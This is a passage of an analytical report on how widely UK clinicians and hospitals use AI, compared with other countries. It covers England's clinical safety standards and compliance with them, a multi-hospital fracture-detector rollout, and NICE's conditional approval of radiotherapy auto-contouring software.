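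Two-thirds of cancer centres introduced AI during 2025, and 84% of those reported a positive impact. In radiology, only 28% of the departments that introduced AI said it had raised their productivity, while 61% saw no effect. The two censuses used different wording, and "positive impact" is easier to agree to than higher productivity. Still, most cancer centres also report that AI contouring has reduced their workload, which suggests that they have benefited more than radiology departments.

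AI use is highest in Wales among cancer centres and in Northern Ireland in radiology, where every hospital uses it. This is evidence against England's safety standards being a main cause of adoption, because England would then be expected to lead. England supplies more than 80% of the radiology returns, and its results are close to the UK average. Scotland had the lowest use in radiology, at 38% of health boards, which alone would support the argument that the standards helped.

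Scotland's 38% is probably five boards out of 13, judging from the other Scottish percentages in the census, and a board that serves a large city counts the same as one that serves a few islands. Scottish boards were also the least likely to have introduced any measure to raise productivity, with or without AI. That suggests a general shortage of time or money for improvements, which would hold back AI whatever the safety rules were. Northern Ireland's figure shows that its hospitals have AI tools, but not how much anyone relies on them. No clinical director there reported that AI had any effect on radiologists' workload.

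### Physicians and rheumatologists

No other specialty has a census like this. The broadest survey is the Royal College of Physicians' snapshot of June 2025, which covered doctors across the medical specialties. Of 571 respondents, 16% used AI in their clinical practice every day, 15% weekly and 6% monthly. Another 33% used it rarely and 30% never. The college emailed the survey to 18,808 members and fellows, so about 3% answered. Because the snapshot also asked about obesity, smoking and climate change, it may have drawn fewer AI enthusiasts than a survey about AI alone, but the response rate is too low to be sure.

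Some physicians benefit from AI that they don't operate. Of the 317 respondents who answered a question about which clinical tasks AI supported in their organisation, 42% named the interpretation of radiology or pathology images, 29% AI scribes for outpatient notes or letters, and 19% support for clinical decisions. A chest physician who reads a report that a radiologist prepared with AI might reasonably tick "never" when asked about using AI.

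*Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology* (Canagarajah, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a British Society for Rheumatology survey that ran from June 2025 to January 2026. Of the 218 respondents, 106 were consultants and 32 were trainee specialists. The rest included nurses, pharmacists and non-clinical researchers. Among the 155 who answered the question about clinical practice, 23% used AI daily, 17% weekly, 21% monthly and 39% never.

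The 40% figure for at least weekly use makes AI adoption in the specialty look further along than it was, because few respondents used diagnostic or decision support tools. Of the 173 people who answered a question about tools, two-thirds used large language models (the technology behind chatbots), with ChatGPT accounting for 45%. Another 17% used AI scribes. Only three people (2%) used an AI diagnostic tool, and four used an AI decision support system.

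Their most common use of AI was looking up medical facts, at 45%. More than a quarter used it to correct the grammar or spelling of clinical documents, 21% to suggest possible diagnoses in complex cases, and 8% to draw up treatment plans. In the free-text answers, some respondents counted reading the AI summary at the top of a Google search as using AI. Including these summaries will produce high figures for AI use, because people have to scroll past them to avoid using AI.

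Only 28 of 159 respondents (18%) said their workplace had introduced an AI tool and was actively using it. Another 21% said their organisation was exploring AI but hadn't introduced any, and 20% knew of early discussions. Sixty-three respondents used AI daily or weekly. Since only 28 respondents reported an active workplace tool, at least 35 of these frequent users did not, so most of the frequent use probably didn't come from tools their hospitals had introduced.

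### Chatbots that hospitals did not provide

Most of the UK framework doesn't apply to a chatbot that a doctor uses on their own phone. The chatbot is not a medical device if its maker offers it only as a general assistant, and England's safety standard for hospitals doesn't apply if the hospital hasn't deployed it. The doctor still has professional duties, and data protection law still covers patients' details, but the maker hasn't written a clinical safety case and no hospital has assessed the chatbot for the task.

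Physicians seem to use personal AI tools at work often. Of the 305 who answered a question about this in the Royal College of Physicians' snapshot, 69% used their personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions, and 21% used a personal AI scribe. The 69% may overstate the share among all physicians, because those who skipped the question may well have had nothing to report. It represents about 210 people, or 37% of the 571 who said how often they used AI. Even 37% is a large share for a practice that national bodies have not approved.

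A more recent survey found much the same among health workers generally. *Artificial Intelligence Use Among Health Care Professionals* (Sezgin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 268 people in the UK and 256 in the United States between January and March 2026. In the UK, 40% used AI tools for work through a personal account or tool, 25% through a separate product their employer had approved, and 22% through software built into their work systems. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Across both countries, 60% of physicians used personal tools, about twice the share among nurses.

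The United States works under quite different rules, which makes it a useful comparison. About 24% of respondents in each country had used no AI at work in the previous 30 days. The Americans were more likely to use it for the tasks closest to diagnosis, namely clinical decision support (29% against 20%) and imaging or diagnostics (about 11% against 6%). The British framework evidently didn't produce wider use among this group. But Sezgin and colleagues recruited through a website that pays people to answer surveys, and more than half of the respondents were nurses. The 6% for imaging therefore doesn't contradict the radiology census, which covers a specialty that hardly appears in this sample.

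Generative AI has spread among GPs with almost no institutional help. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, surveyed 1,005 GPs in January 2025 and found that 25% had used generative AI in clinical practice, up from 20% of a separate sample a year earlier. The questions were part of a regular monthly survey that offered a shopping voucher, and 94% of those who agreed to take part finished it. Participation probably depended less on an interest in AI than it did in the surveys of specialists.

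Among the GPs who used generative AI, 71% used ChatGPT, or about 18% of all the GPs surveyed. The Nuffield Trust found a similar share, 15%, using tools they had obtained themselves. Most GPs (85%) said their employer had not encouraged generative AI in the past year, but only 3% said their employer had prohibited it, and 95% had received no training from their employer.

GPs whose employers encouraged AI were more likely to use it, which could mean that encouragement works or that practices keen on AI attract doctors who are too. GPs whose employers had prohibited it were also more likely to use it, but there were only 35 of them, and some practices may have banned it because they had noticed people using ChatGPT. Formal encouragement can't explain most of the use, since few GPs had received any.

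Specialists usually get imaging and contouring software after it has been certified as a medical device and their hospital has bought it, so national guidance can influence its use. Most of the use recorded in the two censuses is therefore of a kind that the UK framework was designed to govern, though this doesn't prove that hospitals completed the required safety work. AI scribes only partly fit this pattern, because hospitals buy some of them and doctors sign up for others on their own.

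If guidance and standards increased specialists' use of AI, the evidence should be in radiology and radiotherapy. The fact that 40% of rheumatology staff used AI every week is weak evidence of this effect, because few of them were using products that had been through the framework.

### Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and Europe's radiologists

The Irish survey, EY's *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), allows the closest comparison with British physicians. More than 500 physicians responded in late 2025, and 58% had used AI in clinical practice at least once during the previous year. Of those users, 60% used it at least weekly, or about 35% of all respondents. The equivalent British figure from the Royal College of Physicians, combining daily and weekly users, was 31%.

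Physicians in the two countries seem to use AI about equally often, since a gap of four points between two voluntary surveys is too small to mean much. The Irish survey took place about half a year later, when more doctors everywhere had probably tried a chatbot, but some of its respondents had retired or worked in non-clinical roles, which would tend to lower the Irish figure. In Ireland, 86% of those who used AI were using generative AI.

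Italian physicians seem to use AI much less than British ones. Cofini, Muselli and colleagues (2026), in *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, surveyed 587 Italian physicians between September 2024 and March 2025, and 21.6% had ever used AI in clinical practice. In the previous year, 7.7% had used it for diagnostic imaging and 7.2% had used diagnostic chatbots. In the British snapshot, 70% of physicians used AI at least rarely. Some of that gap must come from differences in the questions, because a doctor who has tried ChatGPT twice can choose "rarely" but may answer no when asked about using AI in practice.

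The Italian sample was also unusual. Cofini and colleagues recruited it by snowball sampling, in which participants pass the survey on to colleagues, and 59% of respondents worked in central Italy. The largest specialty was hygiene and preventive medicine, at 16%, whose doctors have little reason to use imaging software. British physicians probably used AI more than Italian ones at that time, but the survey isn't a sound basis for estimating how much more, and it contains almost no information about Italian radiology departments.

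In *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to survey every oncologist in Luxembourg in January and February 2026, and 25 of the 42 replied. All 25 had used a large language model, but 28% had used one only in their private lives and 52% only for non-clinical work, so ranking countries by this figure would overstate clinical use in Luxembourg. Five (20%) used AI for clinical decision support, though with so few respondents the margin of error runs from 9% to 39%. Only two respondents were radiation oncologists, too few for a meaningful comparison with British radiotherapy.

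*Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) describes a Europe-wide survey that is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2024, 48% of respondents from the European Society of Radiology were using AI in clinical practice, and another 25% planned to. The society had contacted about 28,000 members, of whom 572 (2%) completed the survey. Over half of the respondents worked in university or teaching hospitals, which are more likely than small hospitals to try new technology.

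The same survey gives a reason to doubt that knowing the rules makes radiologists comfortable with AI. Only 29% of the respondents who used AI said they were familiar with both the device classification of their certified tools and the requirements for monitoring them after sale. The others may have trusted a colleague or the hospital to know about these things.

### Whether Britain is ahead

The results look as though they belong in a league table, but hardly any two of them measure the same thing:

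| Group | Date | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK cancer centres | 2025 | Centres with at least one AI tool | 81% |
| UK radiology departments | 2025 | Departments with at least one AI tool, including administrative ones | 75% |
| Radiology staff, mostly in Europe | January–March 2024 | People using AI in clinical practice | 48% |
| UK rheumatology staff | June 2025–January 2026 | People using AI clinically at least weekly | 40% |
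| Irish physicians | Late 2025 | People using AI clinically at least weekly | about 35% |
| UK physicians | June 2025 | People using AI clinically at least weekly | 31% |
| UK GPs | January 2025 | People who had used generative AI in clinical practice | 25% |
| Italian physicians | September 2024–March 2025 | People who had ever used AI in clinical practice | 22% |
| Luxembourg oncologists | January–February 2026 | People using AI for clinical decision support | 20% |

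In the comparison most favourable to Britain, 69% of UK radiology departments used AI in 2024, against 48% of respondents to the European society's survey. But if two of a department's 20 radiologists use AI for prostate scans, the whole department counts as using it, although only 10% of its radiologists do. Counting departments therefore raises the UK figure. The low response to the European survey probably raises the other figure too, since people who use AI have more reason to answer questions about it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so UK radiologists could be using AI more than, as much as or less than radiologists elsewhere in Europe.

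Differences in survey dates matter most for chatbots, because their use has spread quickly. Clinician of the Future, an international survey by the publisher Elsevier, found that the share of clinicians using AI for work rose from 26% to 48% in one year. At that rate, the results of two surveys taken six months apart could differ by more than the gap between British and Irish physicians.

That survey is also the clearest evidence against a British lead. According to Clinical Services Journal's *Clinicians’ AI usage and optimism grows despite concerns around trust and reliability*, only 34% of its UK respondents had used AI for work in 2025, against 48% worldwide. The UK had the lowest use, followed by the United States at 36%, and China had the highest, at 71%. The worldwide average doesn't show that the UK was behind France or Germany, but the low UK figure makes it unlikely that British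 clinicians in general were unusually quick to adopt AI.

The UK figure is also uncertain. Evans, writing for Elsevier, reports that the survey covered 1,781 doctors and 425 nurses in 109 countries, an average of about 20 people per country. Even if the UK contributed several times its share, its 34% would rest on a small group. Nearly all of the clinicians who used AI for work (97%) had used a general tool such as ChatGPT, so the survey mainly compares how readily clinicians in different countries use chatbots. Even if that comparison is accurate, British radiology departments could have been well ahead of those in neighbouring countries in using certified imaging software.

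Britain is most plausibly ahead in radiotherapy. A complete census found that four-fifths of British cancer centres use AI for the same well-defined task, and most of the centres report that it saves them work. Confirming a lead would require similar counts from other countries, and the nearest is a survey of German-speaking radiotherapy departments, discussed later with contouring. AI use is clearly widespread in British radiology, but there is no comparable count of French, German or Dutch departments to show whether this is unusual. For physicians in other specialties, the evidence leans against a British lead. British physicians use AI about as much as Irish physicians and probably more than Italian ones, but they belong to a group of clinicians that reported less use than the world average.

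## What the clinical safety standards require and how far they are followed

England's clinical risk standards are DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for hospitals. Radiology departments and cancer centres mostly use AI that their hospitals have bought, so the hospitals had a chance to apply the standards to it. For most of their software, however, NHS organisations in England have no record that anyone followed both standards.

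### The legal duty

The NHS adopted both standards in 2009, according to *Applicability of DCB 0129 and DCB 0160* by NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT before it became part of NHS England. Section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 later gave the standards a legal basis.

The Act originally required health bodies only to "have regard to" the standards, although official pages such as NHS Digital's *Clinical risk management standards* describe compliance as mandatory under the Act. NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* explains that, under the original duty, a body did not have to comply if it had a justification. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, bodies that failed to comply faced no consequences.

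Parliament has since strengthened the duty. Under section 250, *Powers to publish information standards*, organisations now "must comply" with a standard that applies to them, and since February 2026 a standard can also apply directly to IT suppliers. However, although the existing clinical safety standards are described as mandatory, health bodies still need only have regard to them, according to the supporting information for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Future versions will probably use the new powers.

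The original Act did not bind manufacturers. The duty applied to them indirectly, through a clause in DCB0160 that requires a hospital buying a health IT system to make sure that the manufacturer and the product comply with DCB0129. The hospital may be the only organisation that checks this.

### Which AI tools the standards cover

The standards may not cover a radiology department's AI. According to NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance*, they apply to products whose development or use in England is at least partly publicly funded, and which support health or social care and influence patients' care in real time or close to it. A medical device must also be "implemented" within a health IT system, which NHS Digital's *Terms and definitions* explains as built into the system or part of it. The standards do not apply to a device that is only connected to the hospital's network, which is classed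 as "integrated".

The standards therefore cover a heart-risk calculator inside a GP's record system, but not the software that runs an insulin pump or an X-ray machine. Many imaging tools are harder to classify, because they run on their own server and exchange images with the hospital's picture archive. Shahidipour (2026), a clinical lead at NHS England, writes in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the standards do not apply to standalone medical-device software, even in an NHS hospital. Yet the standards define a health IT system as any product that provides electronic information for health or care purposes. By that definition, a program that finds cancers on chest X-rays would itself be a health IT system.

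As a result, the standards cover an AI scribe that the MHRA has decided is not a medical device, but may not cover a certified cancer detector. NHS Digital recommends following both standards whether or not the law requires it, except for software inside a physical device. In radiology, this exception means the standards can't have helped to bring in AI that is part of a scanner.

### From hazard log to safety case

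The manufacturer and the hospital go through much the same steps, each for its own part of the risk:

1. Each appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety. The training typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it online, according to Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*.
2. The officer and colleagues write a risk management plan, which sets out who is responsible for what and how much risk is acceptable.
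3. They start a hazard log, a list of the ways in which the product could harm a patient. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* mentions design flaws, incorrect use and outright failure.
4. They score each hazard for severity and likelihood, add controls where the score is too high, and score it again.
5. They write a clinical safety case report, which summarises the evidence and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.
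6. They return to the log and the report when the software changes or an incident reveals a new risk. The hospital also has to assess the risks of taking the system out of use.

The scoring uses a grid. The one below comes from the safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which sets out what shared care records should contain:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
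|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and the organisation must reduce the risk. A 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if further reduction would cost more than it is worth, and a 1 needs no action.

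In an invented example, an emergency department plans to use a tool that marks suspected fractures on X-rays. One hazard is that the tool fails to mark a broken ankle, a junior doctor takes the unmarked image as an all-clear, and the patient goes home and walks on the broken ankle. The bone shifts and the patient needs an operation. The safety officer classes this as a severe injury to one patient, with recovery expected in the short term, which makes the severity "considerable". The likelihood is "medium", which the grid defines only as "possible". Together, the two ratings give a score of 3.

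The department then adds a control: a radiologist will read every X-ray by the next morning, whatever the tool showed, and staff will call back any patient with a missed fracture. The tool will miss as many fractures as before, but most patients will be back in hospital before the bone shifts. The likelihood of harm falls to "low", meaning that it could occur but usually won't, and the score falls to 2.

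If the team had instead imagined an 80-year-old with a broken hip, they might have classed the harm as "major". The score would then have been 3 both before and after the control, even though the control would have been just as effective. The grid also gives no percentages for its likelihood categories, so two careful teams could score the same hazard differently. The written reasoning is therefore more informative than the score.

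### Why each hospital writes its own case

The morning reading of X-rays is a control that only the hospital can provide. A hospital that takes ten days to report X-rays from its emergency department can't copy the first hospital's safety case, even if it has bought the same software. The manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for all its customers, but each hospital has to assess the product in its own setting under DCB0160.

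*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the setting can matter. It describes a planned safety case for software that listens to emergency calls in Wales and alerts the call handler to a possible cardiac arrest. The software's Danish developer had trained it on Danish, Swedish, American English and Australian English, and was still testing it on British English. The Welsh service would also need evidence that it could handle calls in Welsh, which are too few to provide much training data. In an earlier trial in Denmark, the software recognised cardiac arrests better than the call handlers did, but handlers who had its help did not improve significantly, which figures for the software's accuracy alone would not have shown.

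Safety cases were first used in the nuclear industry and later spread to railways, petrochemicals and the military. Sujan and colleagues explain that in a safety case, an organisation normally has to show that it has understood the relevant risks and dealt with them. This differs from assuming that a product is safe because its maker followed the right technical standards.

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, covers harm to the people who use a device as well as to patients, while the English standards consider only patients. But ISO 14971 is primarily for manufacturers and does not require a clinical safety officer. It also lets the manufacturer keep its risk file private as long as the instructions or labelling disclose the remaining risks, whereas DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to give the hospital its safety case report.

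Shahidipour says that following both ISO 14971 and DCB0129 is not duplication, though the same article advises manufacturers to base their DCB0129 work on their ISO 14971 documents. The hospital's assessment is harder to replace, because ISO 14971 does not require anyone to examine how a particular emergency department will use the product.

### The 2025 freedom-of-information study

No national body tracks whether hospitals do this work. In February and March 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests, which public bodies must answer by law, to 239 NHS organisations in England. These were 187 hospital, community and mental health trusts, 10 ambulance trusts and 42 integrated care boards. The researchers asked how many digital health technologies each organisation was using and how many of these had a safety case report under each standard.

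By June, 204 organisations (85%) had replied, and 178 of them gave a number of technologies. The total was 14,747 deployments. A product in use at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments, since each hospital needs its own DCB0160 case. Fewer organisations could say which documents they held, so the percentages rest on smaller and slightly different totals:

| What the organisation held | Organisations that answered | Deployments covered | Share of those deployments |
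|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety case reports | 147 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Only the manufacturer's (DCB0129) | 143 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Only its own (DCB0160) | 147 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 143 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because they are based on different totals. Oskrochi and colleagues also state that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance. They counted 5,982 and reached the larger number by assuming that the deployments without data were much like the rest.

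The median organisation had both documents for 25.6% of its technologies. This is higher than the 17.3% for all deployments because the median gives an organisation with five systems the same weight as one with 600, and organisations with many systems tended to have both documents for a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations had both documents for everything they used. Eight were integrated care boards, which typically use only a few systems, but one was a trust with 50. Sixteen organisations had no fully documented system.

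The trusts evidently disagreed about what to count. One reported 1,115 technologies, three reported only three each, and one organisation counted only its five core record systems. An organisation that counts so narrowly probably looks more compliant than it is, since hospitals are likely to have assessed their main record system first. Oskrochi and colleagues therefore think the real gap is wider than reported.

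Some organisations explained why documents were missing. One did not request the DCB0129 report when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default", and did not record whether they had. Another had begun its safety process only in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A third reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or during further development. Others said they had no central register of clinical systems.

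Oskrochi and colleagues call such responses substandard and say that assurance has been a legal requirement since 2012. Their legal criticism is a little too strong, because the duty to have regard to a standard allowed justified exceptions. But a hospital without a list of its systems can hardly have found a good reason to exempt each one.

The study counted documents, so it can't show how many patients came to harm. A hospital may have assessed a system carefully and lost the report, or may hold a report copied from a template. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues point to faults that went undetected for years, including an error in one version of a heart-risk calculator that affected at least 260,000 people between 2009 and 2016. Such faults show that a record without reported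 problems is poor evidence of safety, though a safety case might not have found the calculator error either.

### What the missing documents mean for adoption

NHS England tells hospitals that if a technology does not meet the standards, "you should not adopt it". It also says the framework lets organisations "innovate confidently", and credits the standards with supporting the safe introduction of electronic records and decision-support software. Yet hospitals were using thousands of systems without either document, so a complete safety case can't have been a precondition for adopting them, and managers can't have been reassured by reports they had never seen.

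The missing documents also suggest that the standards were not a serious obstacle, since a hospital that ignores a rule is not delayed by it. But the researchers asked only about technologies in use, so their figures would leave out any product that a hospital rejected because its safety case was missing. The national order to stop using non-compliant AI scribes shows that the standards can block a product.

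None of the figures separate AI from other software. The deployments include electronic records, prescribing systems and anything else that an organisation regarded as health IT. The median trust had 49 deployments. If three were AI tools, fully documenting all three rather than none would raise the trust's compliance rate by only about six percentage points.

AI imaging tools may well do better than the average, because most are recent purchases and several organisations said they assessed new systems while leaving old ones alone. Suppliers hoping to sell to many NHS hospitals also have good reason to write a DCB0129 report, because the DTAC purchasing checklist includes one. In the radiologists' trade press, RAD Magazine's *From procurement to post-market surveillance* includes compliance with both standards among the preparations it advises departments to make for AI.

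The standards could also have improved products in ways that hospital records don't show. A manufacturer that wrote a careful hazard log may have fixed faults before selling the software, even if no customer ever asked for the log. That would benefit patients and might help adoption. Establishing this would require comparing products before and after their makers adopted the standard, and the compliance study does not include that comparison.

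### One fracture detector in five hospitals

*Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how hospitals check an AI imaging tool. Five hospitals in England and Wales set out to install HealthVCF, a CE-marked Class IIa device made by Nanox AI. The tool searches CT scans ordered for other reasons for collapsed vertebrae, a type of fracture that is often a sign of osteoporosis. A clinician checks each suspected fracture before the hospital refers the patient to a fracture prevention service. Radiologists' routine reports had missed about half of these fractures.

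The hospitals had advantages that most others would lack. A national research programme paid for the project and for the lead clinicians' time. Oxford, which had used the tool since 2018, shared its completed data protection assessment and a map of the approval process. Even so, the four hospitals that succeeded took 17 to 20 months from the project agreement, or its planned date, to the first scan. The fifth hospital, the only one whose lead clinician had introduced AI before, withdrew from the project.

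Only two of the five information governance teams asked for clinical safety documents such as a hazard log and a safety case report. The standards didn't apply to one of the other three hospitals because it was outside England, so two of the four English hospitals asked. The sample is small and dates from 2022 and 2023, and another department may have handled safety separately. But the result gives little support to the idea that AI tools are nearly always well documented.

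All five teams required a data protection assessment, but they used different forms and disagreed about what else they needed. One required nothing more, while another required nine documents in all. The burden of paperwork didn't match the delay, however:

| Hospital | Clinical safety documents required | Months to data protection approval | Further months to first scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 13 | 7 |
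| B | Yes | 5 | 12 |
| C (outside England) | No | 11 | 9 |
| D | No | 13 | Withdrew |
| E | Yes | 6 | 13 |

The two hospitals that asked for safety documents approved the project fastest. They took longest to install the software, but Vijjhalwar and colleagues attribute those delays to IT. Hospital B's outside radiology supplier would not start until it received £20,000 for IT support, and Hospital E's IT team took six months to answer the first request. There are too few hospitals to prove that safety work is quick, but it is hard to blame the safety standards for the delays when they were just as long where nobody asked for the documents.

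The costs also depended on local arrangements. The project had budgeted £6,110 for the server and its setup. Hospital A's own staff did the work at no extra cost, while Hospital C's supplier charged £15,000. These figures exclude the time staff spent in meetings, on forms or on a safety case, which the researchers did not record.

Hospital D withdrew for reasons that had little to do with the tool's safety. Its information governance team spent a year corresponding about where clinical service ended and research began. Once that was settled, the team brought up concerns about indemnity and purchasing that no other hospital had raised. The timetable for the IT work was also still uncertain, and both sides agreed to stop.

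The installation also produced the kind of fault that a local assessment is meant to deal with. At Hospital B, the rule that forwarded scans to the AI server sent more than 100 copies of the same scan, which flooded the workstation with repeated alerts. The hospital, its supplier and Nanox worked on the problem for twelve weeks without finding the cause. Nanox eventually wrote a patch for that hospital which let through only one scan per patient per day. The patch stopped the duplicates, but presumably it could also hold back a second, different scan taken on the same day. The manufacturer could not have anticipated that possibility in its general safety case, but a hospital following DCB0160 properly would add it to its hazard log.

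Vijjhalwar and colleagues want AI companies to help hospitals fill in the national templates and want hospitals to test the whole system in the background before relying on it. They do not suggest dropping the checks. Their evidence fits best with the complaint that each hospital invents its own procedure.

### The review of the standards

NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, health and care providers and clinical safety officers between January and July 2025. All 11 groups wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory, and they concluded that no existing standard could replace DCB0129 and DCB0160. The participants work with these standards professionally, which may have made them more likely to support keeping them. However, they also found that the standards lacked adequate requirements for AI, for interactions between complex systems and for modern software development,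 in which companies release small changes continuously. They wanted stricter requirements for risky products and more flexibility for the rest, as in the risk classes for medical devices. They also thought that the mechanisms for ensuring compliance were too weak.

A public consultation followed, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026), which ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. It mainly sought the views of people with experience of the standards. NHS England has promised to publish a summary of the responses and its plan for revising the standards, but seems not to have done so by early December 2026. The 2018 versions remain in force.

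In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Clive Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, considers the standards "the right instrument" but thinks organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement. He wants clinical safety officers to have more time, authority and protection, and patients to have a place in the process. Oskrochi and colleagues similarly report that officers sometimes have to challenge senior managers during a purchase, which is difficult for somebody with little experience and perhaps 12 hours' training. They propose a central database of manufacturers' safety cases and a way for hospitals to share their own, so that a hospital could start from what others had learned about the same product.

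Revised standards could affect adoption more than the present ones have. If NHS England uses its new powers and checks compliance, hospitals that have treated the safety case as optional will need one before they switch on a new AI tool. The same few safety officers will also have to assess thousands of older systems. That could slow the introduction of AI for a while, unless hospitals can share assessments or the new standards exempt low-risk products from some requirements. Enforcement will be uneven, because the amended Act allows action against private providers and suppliers that fail to comply, while the main legal pressure on NHS trusts is a condition in their operating licence.

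## Radiotherapy contouring: use under conditional national approval

Four-fifths of UK cancer centres use AI to outline organs or tumours for radiotherapy, and NICE recommended nine products for this task in September 2023. This is where national guidance seems most likely to have brought AI into specialists' routine use, although dozens of centres were using the software before NICE recommended it. NHS England later cancelled the funding meant to bring it to every English department.

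### What the software draws and what staff check

External beam radiotherapy directs radiation at a tumour from outside the body. Before treatment, staff contour the patient's planning scan by outlining the target, which should receive a high dose, and the organs at risk, which should receive as little as possible. The rest of the treatment plan depends on these outlines. If the target outline misses the edge of the tumour, that part may get too little radiation. If the bowel outline is too small, the part outside it may get a damaging dose.

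Most contouring products use neural networks trained on scans that people have outlined. Vorbach, Putz and colleagues (2025), in *Contouring in transition*, describe the usual design, a U-Net. The network shrinks the image in stages to pick out large features, then expands it into a map of where each organ lies. Links between matching stages carry over fine detail that the shrinking would otherwise lose. Some products also draft the target, but this seems to help less. Vorbach and colleagues surveyed radiotherapy specialists in German-speaking countries, and only 24 of the 60 whose software could draw targets said this saved time.

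Researchers usually compare a draft with a human outline using the Dice score, which is twice the volume that the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Lovell, Robinson and colleagues at the University of Exeter reviewed the evidence for NICE in *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring to aid radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023). They cite Kuisma's 2020 study of 65 prostate cases, in which Philips's software scored 0.92 for the bladder but 0.69 for the penile bulb, a much smaller structure. Part of that gap may be due to size, because the same error lowers the score more for a small structure. For example, two 40 mm squares offset sideways by 2 mm score 0.95, but two 4 mm squares with the same offset score 0.5. The score also doesn't show whether an error would change the dose that an organ receives.

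A trained professional has to compare every draft contour with the scan and correct it before anyone plans treatment from it. Problems usually occur with small structures, such as the cochlea and the optic nerves, and in patients with unusual anatomy, for example after surgery, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023). In NICE's *Collated consultation comments* (2023), a commenter from an NHS trust complained that one product outlined the bowel so poorly that staff would have done better to start from scratch. A clinician warned that every millimetre matters in treatments that give very high doses over three to five sessions, because small variations do not even out as they might over 30.

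### From topic selection to a conditional recommendation

NICE traditionally waits for firm evidence before it recommends a technology. In an early value assessment, its committee can reject the technology, restrict it to research, or recommend its use while companies gather that evidence.

NICE selected contouring for this process in 2022, according to its *Information pack for draft guidance considerations* (2023). In April 2023, it set out the scope in *Artificial intelligence auto-contouring to aid radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), which covers eleven products and excludes software that hospitals had built themselves.

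The Exeter group then found 79 relevant reports, of which 52 were only conference abstracts, and examined 15 in detail. Two products had no full paper. Samples were often small, most of the research covered the head and neck or the pelvis, and companies had often updated their software since the studies. Lovell and colleagues concluded that there was strong evidence that the products could be useful, since most drafts needed only minor edits or none. They could not say which product was best or whether any of them was good value.

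After a public consultation in August, NICE published its guidance (HTE11) on 27 September 2023. Hospitals could use nine of the products for three years while companies collected more evidence. The other two lacked a CE or UKCA mark. The Society of Radiographers noted in *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) that this was the first time NICE had recommended AI to help professionals in their work.

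The recommendation came with three main conditions. The first was that a trained professional must review every outline. The committee thought that with this safeguard the risk was probably low, partly because neither the studies nor the clinical experts had reported any harm. The lack of reported harm is weak reassurance, because NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring* (2023) records "no relevant evidence identified" on adverse effects of treatment for all nine products.

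NICE also required each product to pass the DTAC purchasing checklist before use. In July 2023, Lovell and colleagues could confirm completed DTAC assessments for only two products, Limbus Contour and MVision. Philips and RaySearch had not applied. One company asked NICE to make clear that hospitals already using the software would not lose access while they waited. NICE replied that DTAC applied to each new purchase or contract renewal, so existing users could presumably continue until their contracts ended.

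Three of the recommended products, including Limbus and MVision, were self-certified Class I devices under older European rules. The MHRA had advised NICE that most contouring software would probably belong in Class IIa or above. NICE recommended the three anyway, because a transition period kept their CE marks valid.

Finally, companies had to collect evidence on how much editing the drafts needed, the reviewers' pay grades, and the total time staff spent on contouring, including review and corrections. NICE warned that its committee could not recommend routine use without this information. It also wanted data on radiation doses, side effects and less-studied parts of the body, but did not treat these as essential. It suggested that departments compare their work before and after installing the software. Companies had six months to confirm that they had arranged to collect the evidence,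 and had to report progress every year. NICE could withdraw the guidance if they didn't.

### The time savings NICE considered

The studies reported savings of between 3 and 80 minutes per plan, but some left out the time staff spent correcting the drafts, which makes a large difference. In one comparison cited by the Exeter group, Strolin and colleagues measured a median of 25 minutes for manual contouring, against 2.3 minutes for MVision plus 10 minutes of corrections. Gorgisyan and colleagues reported 13 minutes by hand and 1.4 minutes with the same software, without counting corrections. NICE's clinical experts expected real savings of 10 to 30 minutes.

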